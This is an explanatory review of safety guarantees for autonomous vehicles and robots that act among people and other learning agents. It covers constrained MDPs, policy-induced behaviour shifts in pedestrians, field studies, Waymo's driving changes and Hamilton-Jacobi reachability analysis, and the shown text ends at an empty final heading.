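# Safety guarantees for systems that act among people and other learning agents

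## What does a safety guarantee assume about other agents?

A safety guarantee for an automated system is a claim that the system will avoid certain bad outcomes, or reach them no more often than a stated rate, as long as a list of assumptions holds. Engineers want such claims for machines that can hurt people or break expensive things. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists typical requirements: a torque limit for a robot arm, an altitude corridor for a drone, a dose limit for a treatment planner, and a minimum distance between a car and anything it might hit.

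Whether a robot arm exceeds its torque limit depends mostly on the arm, its motors and its load, but whether a car keeps its distance from a pedestrian also depends on the pedestrian, who watches the car, guesses what it will do and remembers what similar cars did before. A guarantee for the car therefore includes an assumption about people, even if nobody wrote it down. Guarantees for a robot in a crowd, or for a trading program in a market full of other trading programs, also include assumptions about the other agents.

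### The basic terms

A car approaching a pedestrian at the kerb can be modelled as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns how to act by trial and error. The *state* is everything the model includes about the scene at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. An *action* is what the car does next, such as braking or holding its speed. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses its actions. The *transition model*, P(s' | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s' when the car takes action a in state s. The model also includes a reward, here for making progress. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

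A *constrained Markov decision process*, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999, adds costs to the decision process. A cost function might assign 1 to any step in which the car hits the pedestrian and 0 to every other step. The car's policy must keep the expected total cost below a limit while it maximises reward. This limit allows some collisions if the average is low enough. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast it with a constraint that must hold at every time step, which allows none. Whether a policy satisfies either kind of constraint depends on the transition model P. For example, the expected cost is an average over the futures that P generates, so a policy that meets the limit under one P can exceed it under another.

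The control theory paper *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a *safe set* as a collection of permitted states where, from each state, some choice of control keeps the system inside the collection for the whole period of interest. The definition excludes permitted states from which failure is already unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) that can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop. If a person is standing in its lane 10 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car is already outside the safe set, even though it hasn't hit anyone.

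That calculation assumed that the pedestrian stood still. If the pedestrian can walk, computing the safe set requires first specifying what they might do. The *action bound* is the set of actions that a guarantee allows the other agents to take, and the safe set is the set of states from which the car can avoid failure whatever those agents do within that bound. While the car stops, a pedestrian can cover 4 metres if the bound limits them to 2 metres per second, but 10 metres if it allows them to run at 5 metres per second, so the safe set changes even though the street and brakes are the same.

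A *safety filter* puts the safe set to work while the car is driving. In the account that Wang and colleagues give, it has three parts:

- a monitor, which checks whether the action that the driving software proposes would preserve safety;
- a *fallback policy*, which can keep the car inside the safe set, for instance by braking hard;
- an intervention scheme, which replaces the proposed action when it fails the check.

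If the car starts in the safe set, meaning the states from which the fallback policy can keep it safe, and the filter rejects every action that fails the check, the car stays safe indefinitely. One common version of the check predicts the next state from the proposed action and tests whether that state is still in the safe set. The check is therefore only as reliable as the prediction, including the prediction of what the pedestrian will do.

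A *safety certificate* is a proof or a statistical bound stating that failure is impossible, or rarer than a given rate, under listed assumptions. Control theorists often use the term more narrowly, for a function h that is zero or positive exactly on a safe set. With such a function, an engineer doesn't have to examine every possible trajectory. Under some smoothness conditions, it is enough to check that at every point on the edge of the set, where h is zero, some available control can keep h from falling. How fast h rises or falls depends on the equations of motion, so the method takes those equations as given. Wang and colleagues note two extensions for uncertain systems, one that gives probabilistic guarantees and one that requires safety under every disturbance in a bounded set. An engineer can account for a pedestrian in either way, by assuming a probability distribution over the pedestrian's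 movements or a bound on them.

### How other agents disappear from the model

A Markov decision process has only one decision-maker, so it can't represent both the car and the pedestrian as agents who make choices. A *Markov game* can. Shapley introduced it in 1953 under the name "stochastic game", and Littman brought it into reinforcement learning in 1994. It has a set of agents, a set of states, and actions and a reward for each agent. All agents see the state and move at the same time. The next state depends on the joint action, so the transition model becomes P(s' | s, a, b), where a is the car's action and b is the pedestrian's.

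Now suppose that the pedestrian follows a fixed policy π(b | s), which gives the probability of each action b in state s. The game then collapses into a problem with a single agent:

P'(s' | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s' | s, a, b)

The probability of reaching s' under P' is the sum, over everything the pedestrian might do, of each action's probability times the probability that it leads to s'. P' doesn't take the pedestrian's action as an input, so it looks like an ordinary transition model, and every tool from the previous pages of theory applies to it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states this as an exact result. The car's reward is averaged over the pedestrian's actions in the same way, and the best policy in the reduced problem is the car's best response to that particular π.

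The *fixed-dynamics assumption* is that this π never changes, whatever policy the car adopts and however long it runs. The physics in P(s' | s, a, b) is fixed, because people's opinions of the car don't affect a body's momentum. Only π can change. The assumption is easy to miss because P' has the same form as the laws of motion, and π is no longer visible after the summation.

The reduction also narrows what a good result means. Garrido-Merchán works through a two-state game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. With both policies fixed, the first player earns 6.71 from the starting state. Against an opponent who replies as well as possible, the most that player can guarantee is 4.74. The higher figure is correct, but only for that pair of policies. Likewise, a collision rate from road trials depends on the people the car met as well as on the car.

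A certificate built on an action bound does not need π. It still holds if people change their habits, provided that they stay within the bound. Worst-case games are the extreme case of this approach, but bounds that allow too much can make safety unachievable. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) considers dense traffic in which every other vehicle might try to ram the car, and concludes that the car would then likely collide every few seconds. Engineers therefore choose tighter bounds, often based on what people do. For example, *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives numerical limits on "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour from recorded traffic. Such a bound rests on a weaker form of the same assumption, which is that people may do the recorded things more or less often but will not start doing new ones.

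### Four ways a pedestrian's behaviour can vary

"The pedestrian reacts to the car" can mean several things, with very different consequences for P'. The table also includes a change unrelated to the car, because from inside the car it can look like a reaction.

| What happens | Example | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reaction to the joint state | The pedestrian steps out only when the car is slow or far away | Nothing, if the state includes the pedestrian and the car's speed and distance |
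| Response to the car's policy | Pedestrians step out more often in front of a model with a reputation for yielding | Data from one policy stop predicting results under another |
| Learning from experience | A pedestrian grows bolder each time a car yields | The failure rate moves while the car stays the same, because the pedestrian's memory is a hidden state |
| Drift with outside causes | A school opens nearby, or winter evenings get dark | Old data go stale whatever the car does |

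A pedestrian with a fixed reaction is a *reactive agent*, meaning that their actions depend on the car's, though the rule they follow may stay the same. The model can handle a fixed reaction because π(b | s) already depends on the state. If the car brakes, the next state includes its lower speed, and the pedestrian's chance of stepping out changes accordingly. Problems arise when the state omits something the pedestrian reacts to. Suppose the engineers record where the pedestrian stands but not how fast the car is going. In the same recorded state, pedestrians will step out often when the car drives slowly and rarely when it drives fast, so a new driving style will seem to have changed people's habits. Adding the car's speed to the state fixes this. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) makes the same distinction, stating that single-agent methods suffice against opponents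 who do not learn, even ones who act at random.

A response to the policy is harder to deal with. Two scenes at the kerb can be identical in every recorded detail, and people can still behave differently because of what they know or believe about how the car drives. When a change in the system's own policy changes how other agents behave, this is called *policy-induced distribution shift*. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, mark this dependence by writing the transition model with the policy as a subscript, and they point out that offline evaluation on historical data is valid only if the transition model does not depend on the policy. If a team tests a timid car and a bold car against the same recorded pedestrians, the comparison leaves out how pedestrians would respond to each car's policy, which might reverse the result.

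Trivedi and colleagues go further and give conditions under which a step that improves performance in training makes performance in deployment worse. The other agents must respond as well as they can to the new policy, and their response must be strong and harmful to the system. On a street, the response may well not be harmful. People might keep further away from a car that brakes late, which would make a worse car look better. We therefore can't work out from theory alone whether people's response will improve or worsen performance. Certification could still work if people settle into a stable response to one policy and the developer then leaves that policy alone. The transition model would then be fixed again, and someone could measure it afresh, since the number measured under the old policy would not be valid for the new one.

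An *adaptive agent* changes its policy, or rule of behaviour, with experience. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can change when other agents update their policies, even if its own policy and the underlying game stay the same. The result is a *nonstationary environment*, meaning one whose transition model changes over time for whatever reason. Guarantees that assume a fixed model then no longer hold. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, whose convergence proof no longer applies because the target it converges towards is moving.

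If the pedestrian learns by a fixed rule and has a finite memory, the modeller can add that memory to the state, and Garrido-Merchán shows that the reduction becomes exact again. The state then includes facts such as "has seen the car yield four times". But the car cannot observe this memory, so the problem becomes partially observable, and the car has to infer the memory from the behaviour of a stranger it may meet for only three seconds. If the pedestrian is also guessing what the car has inferred, each has beliefs about the other's beliefs, and in general no finite summary of the past is enough. A fixed model of a world with learning agents is therefore mathematically possible, but usually nobody can fill in its details.

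Drift from outside causes, such as darker evenings, also makes old data unreliable, and a car cannot distinguish it from people's learning just by counting how often they step out. The two need different remedies, because redesigning the car's policy cannot prevent changes that the car did not cause. A comparable street without such cars can help separate them. Outside drift should appear there too, while changes from people learning from the car should be much smaller, at least until people carry the habit across town. Trivedi and colleagues also separate the two by cause, and give seasonal variation as an example of outside drift.

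### The step-out example

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Treat each encounter between the car and a pedestrian as one step. Before launch, the developer finds that pedestrians step out in 5% of encounters, and that when they do, the car fails to stop in 0.2% of cases. When they wait, nothing happens. The reduction formula then has one term that matters:

0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001

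The developer certifies a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters. Suppose that the measurement was honest and the sample large.

Over the following year, people learn that this car yields, and they now step out in front of it in half of all encounters. The car has the same software and brakes, and it still stops in 99.8% of the cases where someone steps out. The failure rate is now 0.5 × 0.002, or 1 in 1,000 encounters. A fleet with 100,000 encounters a day would fail to stop 100 times a day, up from 10. To offset the change in pedestrians' behaviour and return to the certified rate, the developer would have to cut the car's failure rate when someone steps out from 0.2% to 0.02%.

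The developer could have certified a rate that would hold however often people stepped out. Assuming that they step out every time gives a failure rate of 0.2%, or 1 in 500. That is twenty times the rate on the original certificate, and a regulator might well refuse it. It would also still depend on people stepping out in the same manner. Confident pedestrians may leave the kerb later, or without looking up. If that raised the car's failures to 0.5% of step-outs, the rate would be 1 in 400 even with people stepping out only half the time, which is worse than the supposed worst case. Only observation can show how far real people change their behaviour in this way around real machines.

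## Do people change their behaviour around machines?

In the step-out example, pedestrians became ten times as likely to step out once they knew the car would yield. Researchers had reasons to expect a change like this before there were many automated cars to observe, but the measurements so far are less complete than the theory.

### The crossing game

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to analyse how pedestrians and automated cars would interact. He started from chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A pedestrian and a driver at a crossing without lights play a version of this game, since each wants to go first but neither wants a collision. On most streets today the pedestrian gives way, even with the right of way, because the pedestrian would be hurt far more in a collision and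 the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car that always brakes removes these reasons to give way. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball wrote that people could then cross "with impunity", provided that they left the car enough distance to stop.

Some invented numbers show how the choice works. Suppose that crossing now is worth 1 to the pedestrian and that a collision costs 1,000. If p is the chance, in the pedestrian's opinion, that the car will not stop, then stepping out is worth

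1 − 1,000 × p

and waiting is worth 0. The pedestrian gains by stepping out once p falls below 0.1%. At 1%, stepping out is worth −9. At 0.11% it is worth −0.1, and at 0.09% it is worth +0.1. A manufacturer could therefore cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.11% and see no change at the kerb, then make one more small improvement and see this pedestrian step out every time. Across a whole city the change would be less sudden, because some people are in more of a hurry than others and some are more afraid of cars. But years of stable behaviour would still be poor evidence that the next improvement will leave it stable.

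The same arithmetic applies to the step-out example. Suppose the 95% of people who waited have the stakes above and know the car's true failure rate. At 0.2% they keep waiting, and the certified rate of 1 in 10,000 holds. If the developer improves the car until it fails only 0.02% of the time, everybody steps out. The overall failure rate becomes 1 × 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000, so the old certificate is wrong: the car hits people twice as often, even though it fails to stop a tenth as often. Those 95% are still better off by their own reckoning, since each crossing is worth 0.8 to them after allowing for the risk.

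All this requires pedestrians to know which cars are automated, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes in its account of Millard-Ball's paper. If human drivers fail to stop 1% of the time and automated cars 0.01%, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart should keep waiting until about 91% of the cars are automated. A pedestrian who can recognise an automated car has no reason to wait that long.

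Millard-Ball's result is a prediction from a model, and UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* reports that he had not tested it on a street himself. He also expected automated cars to exploit one another by cutting in front of cars that would reliably brake.

### A car that sometimes refuses to yield

A car that loses because it always gives way could instead give way only some of the time. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, turned the game of chicken into a series of decisions by a vehicle and a pedestrian approaching the same point. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) explains how this model, Sequential Chicken, works. Each side's path is divided into squares, and on each turn both sides simultaneously choose to advance one square or two. The model penalises each side for time lost by slowing down and for a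 crash, which happens if both reach the crossing point together. It measures both penalties in seconds, so the crash penalty is the delay that a person would accept to avoid a crash.

Solving the game backwards from the crossing point gives each side a probability of slowing down on each turn, which rises towards one half as they get closer. Once one side slows down alone, the other goes through at full speed. Each side always has some chance of never slowing down, which stops the other from pushing in every time.

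With the stakes used earlier, a car would have to hold its course in slightly more than 1 in 1,000 conflicts to keep the pedestrian at the kerb. Even at that low rate, the car would be deliberately taking the risk that a safety filter exists to remove. Soni and Fox suggest a milder threat, an uncomfortably close pass. If a close pass counts as a loss of 10 for the pedestrian, the car must make one in more than 10% of conflicts. A developer could in principle combine this with a guarantee against contact, though the guarantee would have less room for error and the street would be less pleasant.

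Soni and Fox ran the model on a real vehicle, a small open-source one-passenger car, with 27 volunteers who each made 20 crossings. Ethics rules made the scene rather artificial. The vehicle never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, the volunteers had to place one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed, and an experimenter on board could cut the power by releasing a handle. When the vehicle and the pedestrian were on course to arrive together, the pedestrian went first in 57% of cases. Volunteers became more likely to slow down as they got closer, much as the model predicts. In the last metre, however, nearly all of them yielded, while the model predicts that about half would.

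The best fit put the crash cost at 3 seconds, which is too low to reflect how much people value not being run over. Soni and Fox suggest that people may have been avoiding an invasion of their personal space, or relying on the experimenter to stop the vehicle. The vehicle's strategy assumed a cost of 100 seconds, so the people it was playing against did not match its model of them.

The experimenter had to make three emergency stops. The volunteers involved all said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three cases are very few, but they show unusually clearly how people can respond to a policy. The instructions had told the volunteers about a fallback, and some pushed harder because of it.

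The experiment provides little evidence about learning, even though each person crossed 20 times, because Soni and Fox fit one curve to all the crossings. To keep the contests even, the experimenter also started the vehicle closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost, which would have hidden much of any increase in pedestrians' boldness.

### First encounters on real streets

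Much of the evidence from ordinary streets comes from "ghost driver" studies, in which a person drives a normal car while wearing a costume shaped like a car seat, so that passers-by see nobody at the wheel. *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare three external displays, including a human face, with no display at all. The study collected more than ten hours of video, with a sample of 520, and 64 survey responses. Many pedestrians said that they still relied on the car's movement to decide when to cross, although they wanted future automated cars to communicate with them. The face drew more and longer glances. Because the study compared displays, it doesn't show how the same people would have treated a car with a visible driver.

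*On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020), a Dutch field study with 130 participants, found that pedestrians changed their behaviour around a car whose driver was hidden.

It describes a change in where people looked. Groups looked at the apparently driverless car for longer than people walking alone did, and the reverse was true for a normal car. This difference may be due to curiosity, and it need not affect who goes first.

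The original study, *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016), found even less. It filmed 67 people meeting a car made to look driverless on the Stanford campus, 49 at a crosswalk and 18 at a traffic circle. Of the 30 who were interviewed, 26 believed the car was driving itself. Yet only two of the 67 clearly tried to avoid walking in front of it, both on a day when the driver was deliberately stopping late and starting again. Others hesitated when the car restarted, but most still crossed. This is close to a null result, but the researchers judged "normal" crossing from the video, had no ordinary car for comparison, and ran the study on a Silicon Valley campus, which is a friendly place to test a robot car.

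Other findings disagree about the direction of the effect. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) found no consensus on whether people cross differently in front of automated cars, and noted that the real-world experiments used low speeds. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) contrasts a study in which most people crossed based on the car's movements with another in which many said they would not cross in front of a driverless vehicle, because nobody could confirm having seen them. By contrast, respondents to a 2022 online survey of 493 people in Australia, summarised in *Wait or cross?* (2026), reported a stronger intention to make risky crossings in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers.

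Some of this disagreement probably arises because the studies ask different questions. People risk nothing by saying what they would do, and even field experiments sometimes leave out the decision that matters. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that in one hidden-driver study the pedestrian never crossed in front of the vehicle.

### Learning over repeated encounters

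People's first encounter with an unfamiliar car can't show how they will behave after a hundred encounters. They might be cautious while the car is new to them and bolder later, or they might stare at it for a week and then go back to their old habits.

Some studies repeat the encounter, but repetition alone does not isolate the effect of experience. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), each cyclist passed a car eight times over two sessions, and the car appeared driverless in half of the passes. The researchers told participants about the automated mode only before the second session, so a difference between the sessions could be due to either that information or experience.

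A virtual-reality experiment by Bindschädel and colleagues (2021), also summarised in *Wait or cross?*, comes closer to showing that people adapt. Its 51 participants crossed earlier in front of automated cars with external displays. When only some of the cars had displays, participants became more cautious around those without. Their behaviour towards one car therefore depended on what they had come to expect from others, so pedestrians could behave differently around a developer's unchanged cars after a competitor added a display.

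Soni and Fox state that pedestrians quickly learn to push in front of a robot that always stops, citing a 2019 video analysis by Madigan and colleagues. Video of passers-by can show people pushing in front, but a study would have to follow the same people, or at least the same street, over time to show that they learned to do so.

The crossing game gives a reason to doubt that people learn how reliably cars stop purely by trial and error. Someone who has stepped out 20 times and seen the car stop every time can, at 95% confidence, rule out only failure chances above about 14%. Ruling out chances above 0.1% takes about 3,000 crossings without an accident. People may well grow confident after five crossings, but if they are at all careful, most of their belief about rare failures has to come from reputation, news and other people's stories. Those beliefs could change across a city within weeks,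 and a publicised crash could reverse them just as fast. A laboratory study with 20 crossings per person would miss such changes.

InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* reports on a video in which a woman in Austin says she goes first at stop signs when the other car is a Waymo, even without the right of way, because she knows it will stop. Her account describes exactly the mechanism in Millard-Ball's model. But it is one driver's own anecdote, posted on a site that rewards boasting, and it doesn't show how many drivers do the same. Other residents in the same article complain that the cars have become more aggressive.

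### Waymo's change of driving style

Those residents may have noticed a real change. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, spent part of 2025 making its cars drive more assertively. In June, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), relaying the San Francisco Chronicle, described cars that began to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, argued that assertive driving is more predictable because other people on the road expect it. According to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*, the company had imagined a trade-off between obeying every traffic law and getting passengers there in reasonable time, but Margines said it had not found one. Waymo claimed that the change made its cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data behind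 that claim.

Bindley (2025) reported the fullest explanation in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, published in the Wall Street Journal that December. Chris Ludwick, another product manager at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said that Waymo needed this to expand in San Francisco, given how busy the city gets, and that cars which are too passive become disruptive. For example, he said, a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get round it, as a human driver would.

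The comparison of the cars to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of is Bindley's own. Ludwick did not say that pedestrians or drivers had learned to exploit the cars, and a parked truck is no evidence that they had. Waymo's stated reasons fit a simpler explanation, that very polite cars work badly in dense traffic from the first day. Either way, the company changed its policy because of how its cars fared among other road users. The adaptation therefore runs in both directions, though nobody has measured how much of it started with the public.

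People then have to adjust to the new policy. One San Francisco pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed its front, which caught him off guard. This is an anecdote too, but it illustrates a problem with using older recordings. Pedestrians filmed around Waymo's cars before the change were reacting to cars that waited longer, so a model fitted to those recordings could mispredict what people do in front of the current cars.

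## How can safety be guaranteed against any opponent?

A forecast of pedestrians' habits is a weak basis for a safety guarantee if those habits depend on how the car drives. Engineers can instead assume a bound on the other agent's actions and check whether the robot can avoid failure even if that agent does the most harmful thing the bound allows. This models the problem as a zero-sum game between a robot that tries to avoid failure and an opponent that tries to cause it.

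Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, began setting out the theory of such games in a 1954 memorandum. He called them differential games because both players steer continuously and differential equations describe their motion. In their 2005 paper *A Time-Dependent Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin turned the theory into a general method for computing which states are dangerous. Control theorists call the method Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, after two nineteenth-century mathematicians whose work on mechanics produced equations of the same kind.

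### The safety margin and the value

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, explains how to replace the yes-or-no question of whether an opponent can force a collision with the numerical question of how close to failure the opponent can push the robot. The numerical answer is easier to compute.

The *safety margin* ℓ(x) measures how far state x is from failure. It is positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in failures. For collisions, ℓ can be the distance between the two agents minus the distance at which they touch.

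The *value* V(x, t) is the smallest margin that occurs between time t and a final time T if the robot acts to maximise that minimum and the opponent acts to minimise it. If V is 0.3 metres, the robot can stay at least 0.3 metres from contact until T, whatever the opponent does. If V is zero or negative, the opponent can force contact. The definition uses the minimum over time because a collision at any moment counts, even if the robot is clear again later.

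The states where V is zero or negative form the *backward reachable tube*. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) defines it as the states from which the disturbance can force the system into failure at some time in the period, despite the controller. In control theory, a "disturbance" is any influence the robot does not control, such as wind, model error or another agent. The tube is computed backwards in time, starting from the failures. Every state outside it is in the safe set for that period.

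### The Isaacs equation

Time can advance in steps or continuously, and the equation for V has a version for each. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, give the version in steps, here with ℓ for the margin:

V(x) = max_u min_d min{ ℓ(x), V(f(x, u, d)) }

The robot chooses action u, the opponent chooses action d from the action bound, and f gives the next state. V(f(x, u, d)) is the worst margin from the next step onwards. The inner minimum takes the smaller of this and the current margin, because the worst moment is either now or later. The opponent picks the d that minimizes the result, and the robot picks the u that maximizes this minimum.

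The order of "max" and "min" determines who sees whose move. Here the robot commits to u first, and the opponent picks d knowing u. Suppose a robot must leave through one of two doorways and an opponent standing between them can block either. The opponent can always block the robot if the robot commits first, but the robot can always get out if the opponent commits first. Hsu and colleagues deliberately give the opponent the advantage, since the resulting guarantee also holds against an opponent that reacts more slowly. However, the opponent doesn't see the robot's future moves. In *A Second-Order Reachable Sets Computation Scheme via a Cauchy-Type Variational Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs Equation* (2022), for example, the pursuer's strategy is a response to the evader's control.

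The robot has an advantage too, because it sees the new state after every step and can respond to it. It needs a policy rather than a fixed plan, and that policy has to work against every policy the opponent might have.

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, give the version for continuous time:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, t), ℓ(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

H(x, t) = max_u min_d ∇V(x, t) · f(x, u, d)

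Here f is the velocity of the state, or how fast each of its coordinates changes. The gradient ∇V gives the change in V per unit of movement in each direction, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. H is that rate when both sides play as well as they can. The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes only because less time remains for something to go wrong.

The difference ℓ − V can't be negative, because the worst margin over a period can't exceed the margin at its start. The outer minimum requires at least one of the two expressions to be zero. If the worst moment lies ahead, ∂V/∂t + H is zero, so V stays constant while both sides play optimally. If the worst moment is now, V equals ℓ. The final condition sets V equal to ℓ at the end of the period, when only the present margin is left.

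Once an engineer has V, the safety filter is simple. It lets the robot take any action while V is above a small threshold, and below that it applies the u that achieves the maximum.

### A pursuit worked out in full

A robot moves at up to 1 m/s across an open floor, and a pursuer moves at up to 1.5 m/s. Both can change direction instantly. They touch when the distance r between them falls to 0.5 metres, so ℓ = r − 0.5. From which distances can the pursuer force contact within four seconds?

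If the pursuer always heads straight for the robot, it reduces the distance by 1.5 metres every second, and the robot can add back at most 1 metre. The distance therefore shrinks by at least 2 metres in four seconds, so a pursuer that starts 2.5 metres away or less makes contact within that time whatever the robot does.

Now suppose that the robot always runs directly away. It adds 1 metre every second, and the pursuer can take off at most 1.5. The distance shrinks by at most 2 metres, so from anywhere beyond 2.5 metres the robot stays out of contact whatever the pursuer does. The two arguments meet at the same radius:

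0.5 + (1.5 − 1) × 4 = 2.5 metres

At this radius and beyond it, the value is

V(r, t) = r − 0.5 − 0.5 × (4 − t)

From 3 metres, for example, V at the start is 0.5, so the robot can end the four seconds with half a metre to spare. The formula also satisfies the Isaacs equation. Each second that passes raises V by 0.5, so ∂V/∂t is 0.5. Each metre of distance raises V by 1, so H is the robot's 1 minus the pursuer's 1.5, or −0.5. These add up to zero, and ℓ − V is 0.5 × (4 − t), which is never negative. The order of moves doesn't matter here, because each agent's movement adds to or subtracts from the distance separately.

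If the pursuer is faster than the robot and has no time limit, no distance is safe. The pursuer needs 19 seconds to make contact from 10 metres and 199 seconds from 100 metres. If the robot is at least as fast as the pursuer, it can keep the distance from shrinking by running away. V then equals ℓ, and only contact is unsafe.

A four-second guarantee therefore doesn't cover the fifth second. A robot at 2.6 metres passes the four-second check, but after one second of running it is at 2.1 metres, which is inside the unsafe radius for the next four seconds. To stay safe, it needs a refuge. Suppose there is a doorway 3 metres ahead that the pursuer can't go through, and the pursuer is directly behind the robot. The robot reaches the doorway in 3 seconds, so it is safe for good if it starts with a lead of more than 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 metres. Engineers call this a reach-avoid game, in which the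 robot has to reach a refuge without failing on the way.

The result also depends on the robot's ability to turn on the spot. Bansal and Tomlin study a one-second pursuit between two vehicles that both travel at a constant 0.75 m/s and turn by at most 3 radians per second, with contact defined as being within 0.25 metres of each other. On the open floor above, equal speeds would leave only contact itself unsafe. But these vehicles need just over a second to turn round, so if they start close together and facing each other, the one trying to escape may be unable to avoid contact however well it steers.

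### Opponents that learn or deceive

The only fact the derivation used about the pursuer is that it can't exceed 1.5 m/s. A pursuer that has watched the robot for a year and read its software still has to choose a velocity within that limit at every moment, and the robot's policy already includes a response to each one. The guarantee therefore covers opponents that learn. It also covers opponents that deceive, such as a pursuer that pretends to walk off and then turns back, because the robot never relied on the pursuer's intentions.

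Likewise, in the step-out example, a certificate that assumed a pedestrian could step out at any moment, at up to a stated speed, would have remained valid after pedestrians' habits changed.

The guarantee does still depend on the physics, the bound and the sensing. Errors in the pursuit example have these effects:

- If the robot manages only 0.8 m/s on a wet floor, the unsafe radius for four seconds is 3.3 metres.
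- If the pursuer can in fact do 2 m/s, the radius is 4.5 metres, and a robot certified as safe at 3 metres can be in contact after 2.5 seconds.
- If the sensors show 2.6 metres when the true distance is 2.3, the pursuer can make contact after 3.6 seconds.

Engineers can allow for limited sensor errors in advance. If distances up to 2.5 metres are unsafe and the sensors may overstate distance by up to 0.3 metres, the robot can treat any measured distance up to 2.8 metres as unsafe. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, assume that the robot can accurately sense the states of both agents at all times. That assumption is hard to meet on a street where parked vans can block the sensors' view.

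A passer-by will seldom come across the one situation that the engineers modelled wrongly, but an opponent who can learn and who profits from that situation may search for it and return to it. Because the worst-case proof removes the opponent's advantage when its assumptions hold, the opponent has more reason to look for mistakes in those assumptions.

### What an exact answer costs

In the open-floor pursuit, a single number describes the state and V has a short formula. Most problems have no such formula, so a computer has to store V at every point of a grid. With 100 points along each coordinate, a grid has a million points in three dimensions and a trillion in six.

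Hsu and colleagues computed such a grid for a small simulated race car with five state variables: two for position and one each for speed, heading and steering angle. The grid has about 91 million values, or roughly 39 points per variable, and takes up 0.7 gigabytes. According to *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), engineers can systematically compute filters of this kind only for systems with five or six state variables, but an accurate model of a flying drone needs 12 and a walking robot needs 30 to 50. At the race car's resolution, a grid for the drone would need about 10 billion billion values.

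Every additional person in the scene adds at least two coordinates to the problem. Splitting the problem into pairs and combining the unsafe states computed for each pair can fail, because separate guarantees against each neighbour don't guarantee safety against all of them together. Bansal and Tomlin show this with a three-vehicle game in which one pursuer tries to make the other two collide with it or with each other. An escape that works against the pursuer alone may steer one vehicle into the other. In one of their simulations, the pursuer started from a state that every pairwise check accepted and still forced the other two to collide.

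### Learning the value with a neural network

Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V at a given state and time. The network learns without examples of correct values. Training picks random states, measures how badly the network's output violates the Isaacs equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. It starts at the final time, where V equals ℓ, and gradually extends to earlier times. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes a later improvement that writes V as ℓ(x) − (T − t) · φ(x, t) and trains only φ. The second term is zero at T, so V equals ℓ exactly at the final time.

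Bansal and Tomlin could compare their network with a conventional solver on the pursuit between two turning vehicles. After about 16 hours of training, the network's error in the unsafe region was 0.43% by volume. Training took 20 hours for a problem with nine coordinates and 25 hours for one with ten, which are far more coordinates than a grid could handle. But they say that the network will inevitably make errors, which makes theoretical guarantees difficult.

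An error of 0.43% is also less reassuring against an opponent than against the weather. Wind would only by chance push the robot into the region that the network misjudges, but an opponent that learns where that region is can steer the robot there every time.

*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) shows that DeepReach converges uniformly to the exact solution, meaning that its largest error anywhere goes to zero in the limit. An engineer can't use this result to determine how wrong a particular network is after 16 hours of training. The paper also mentions methods that enlarge the learned tube so that it contains the true one with high probability, which is a weaker guarantee than certainty.

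### Training against an artificial adversary

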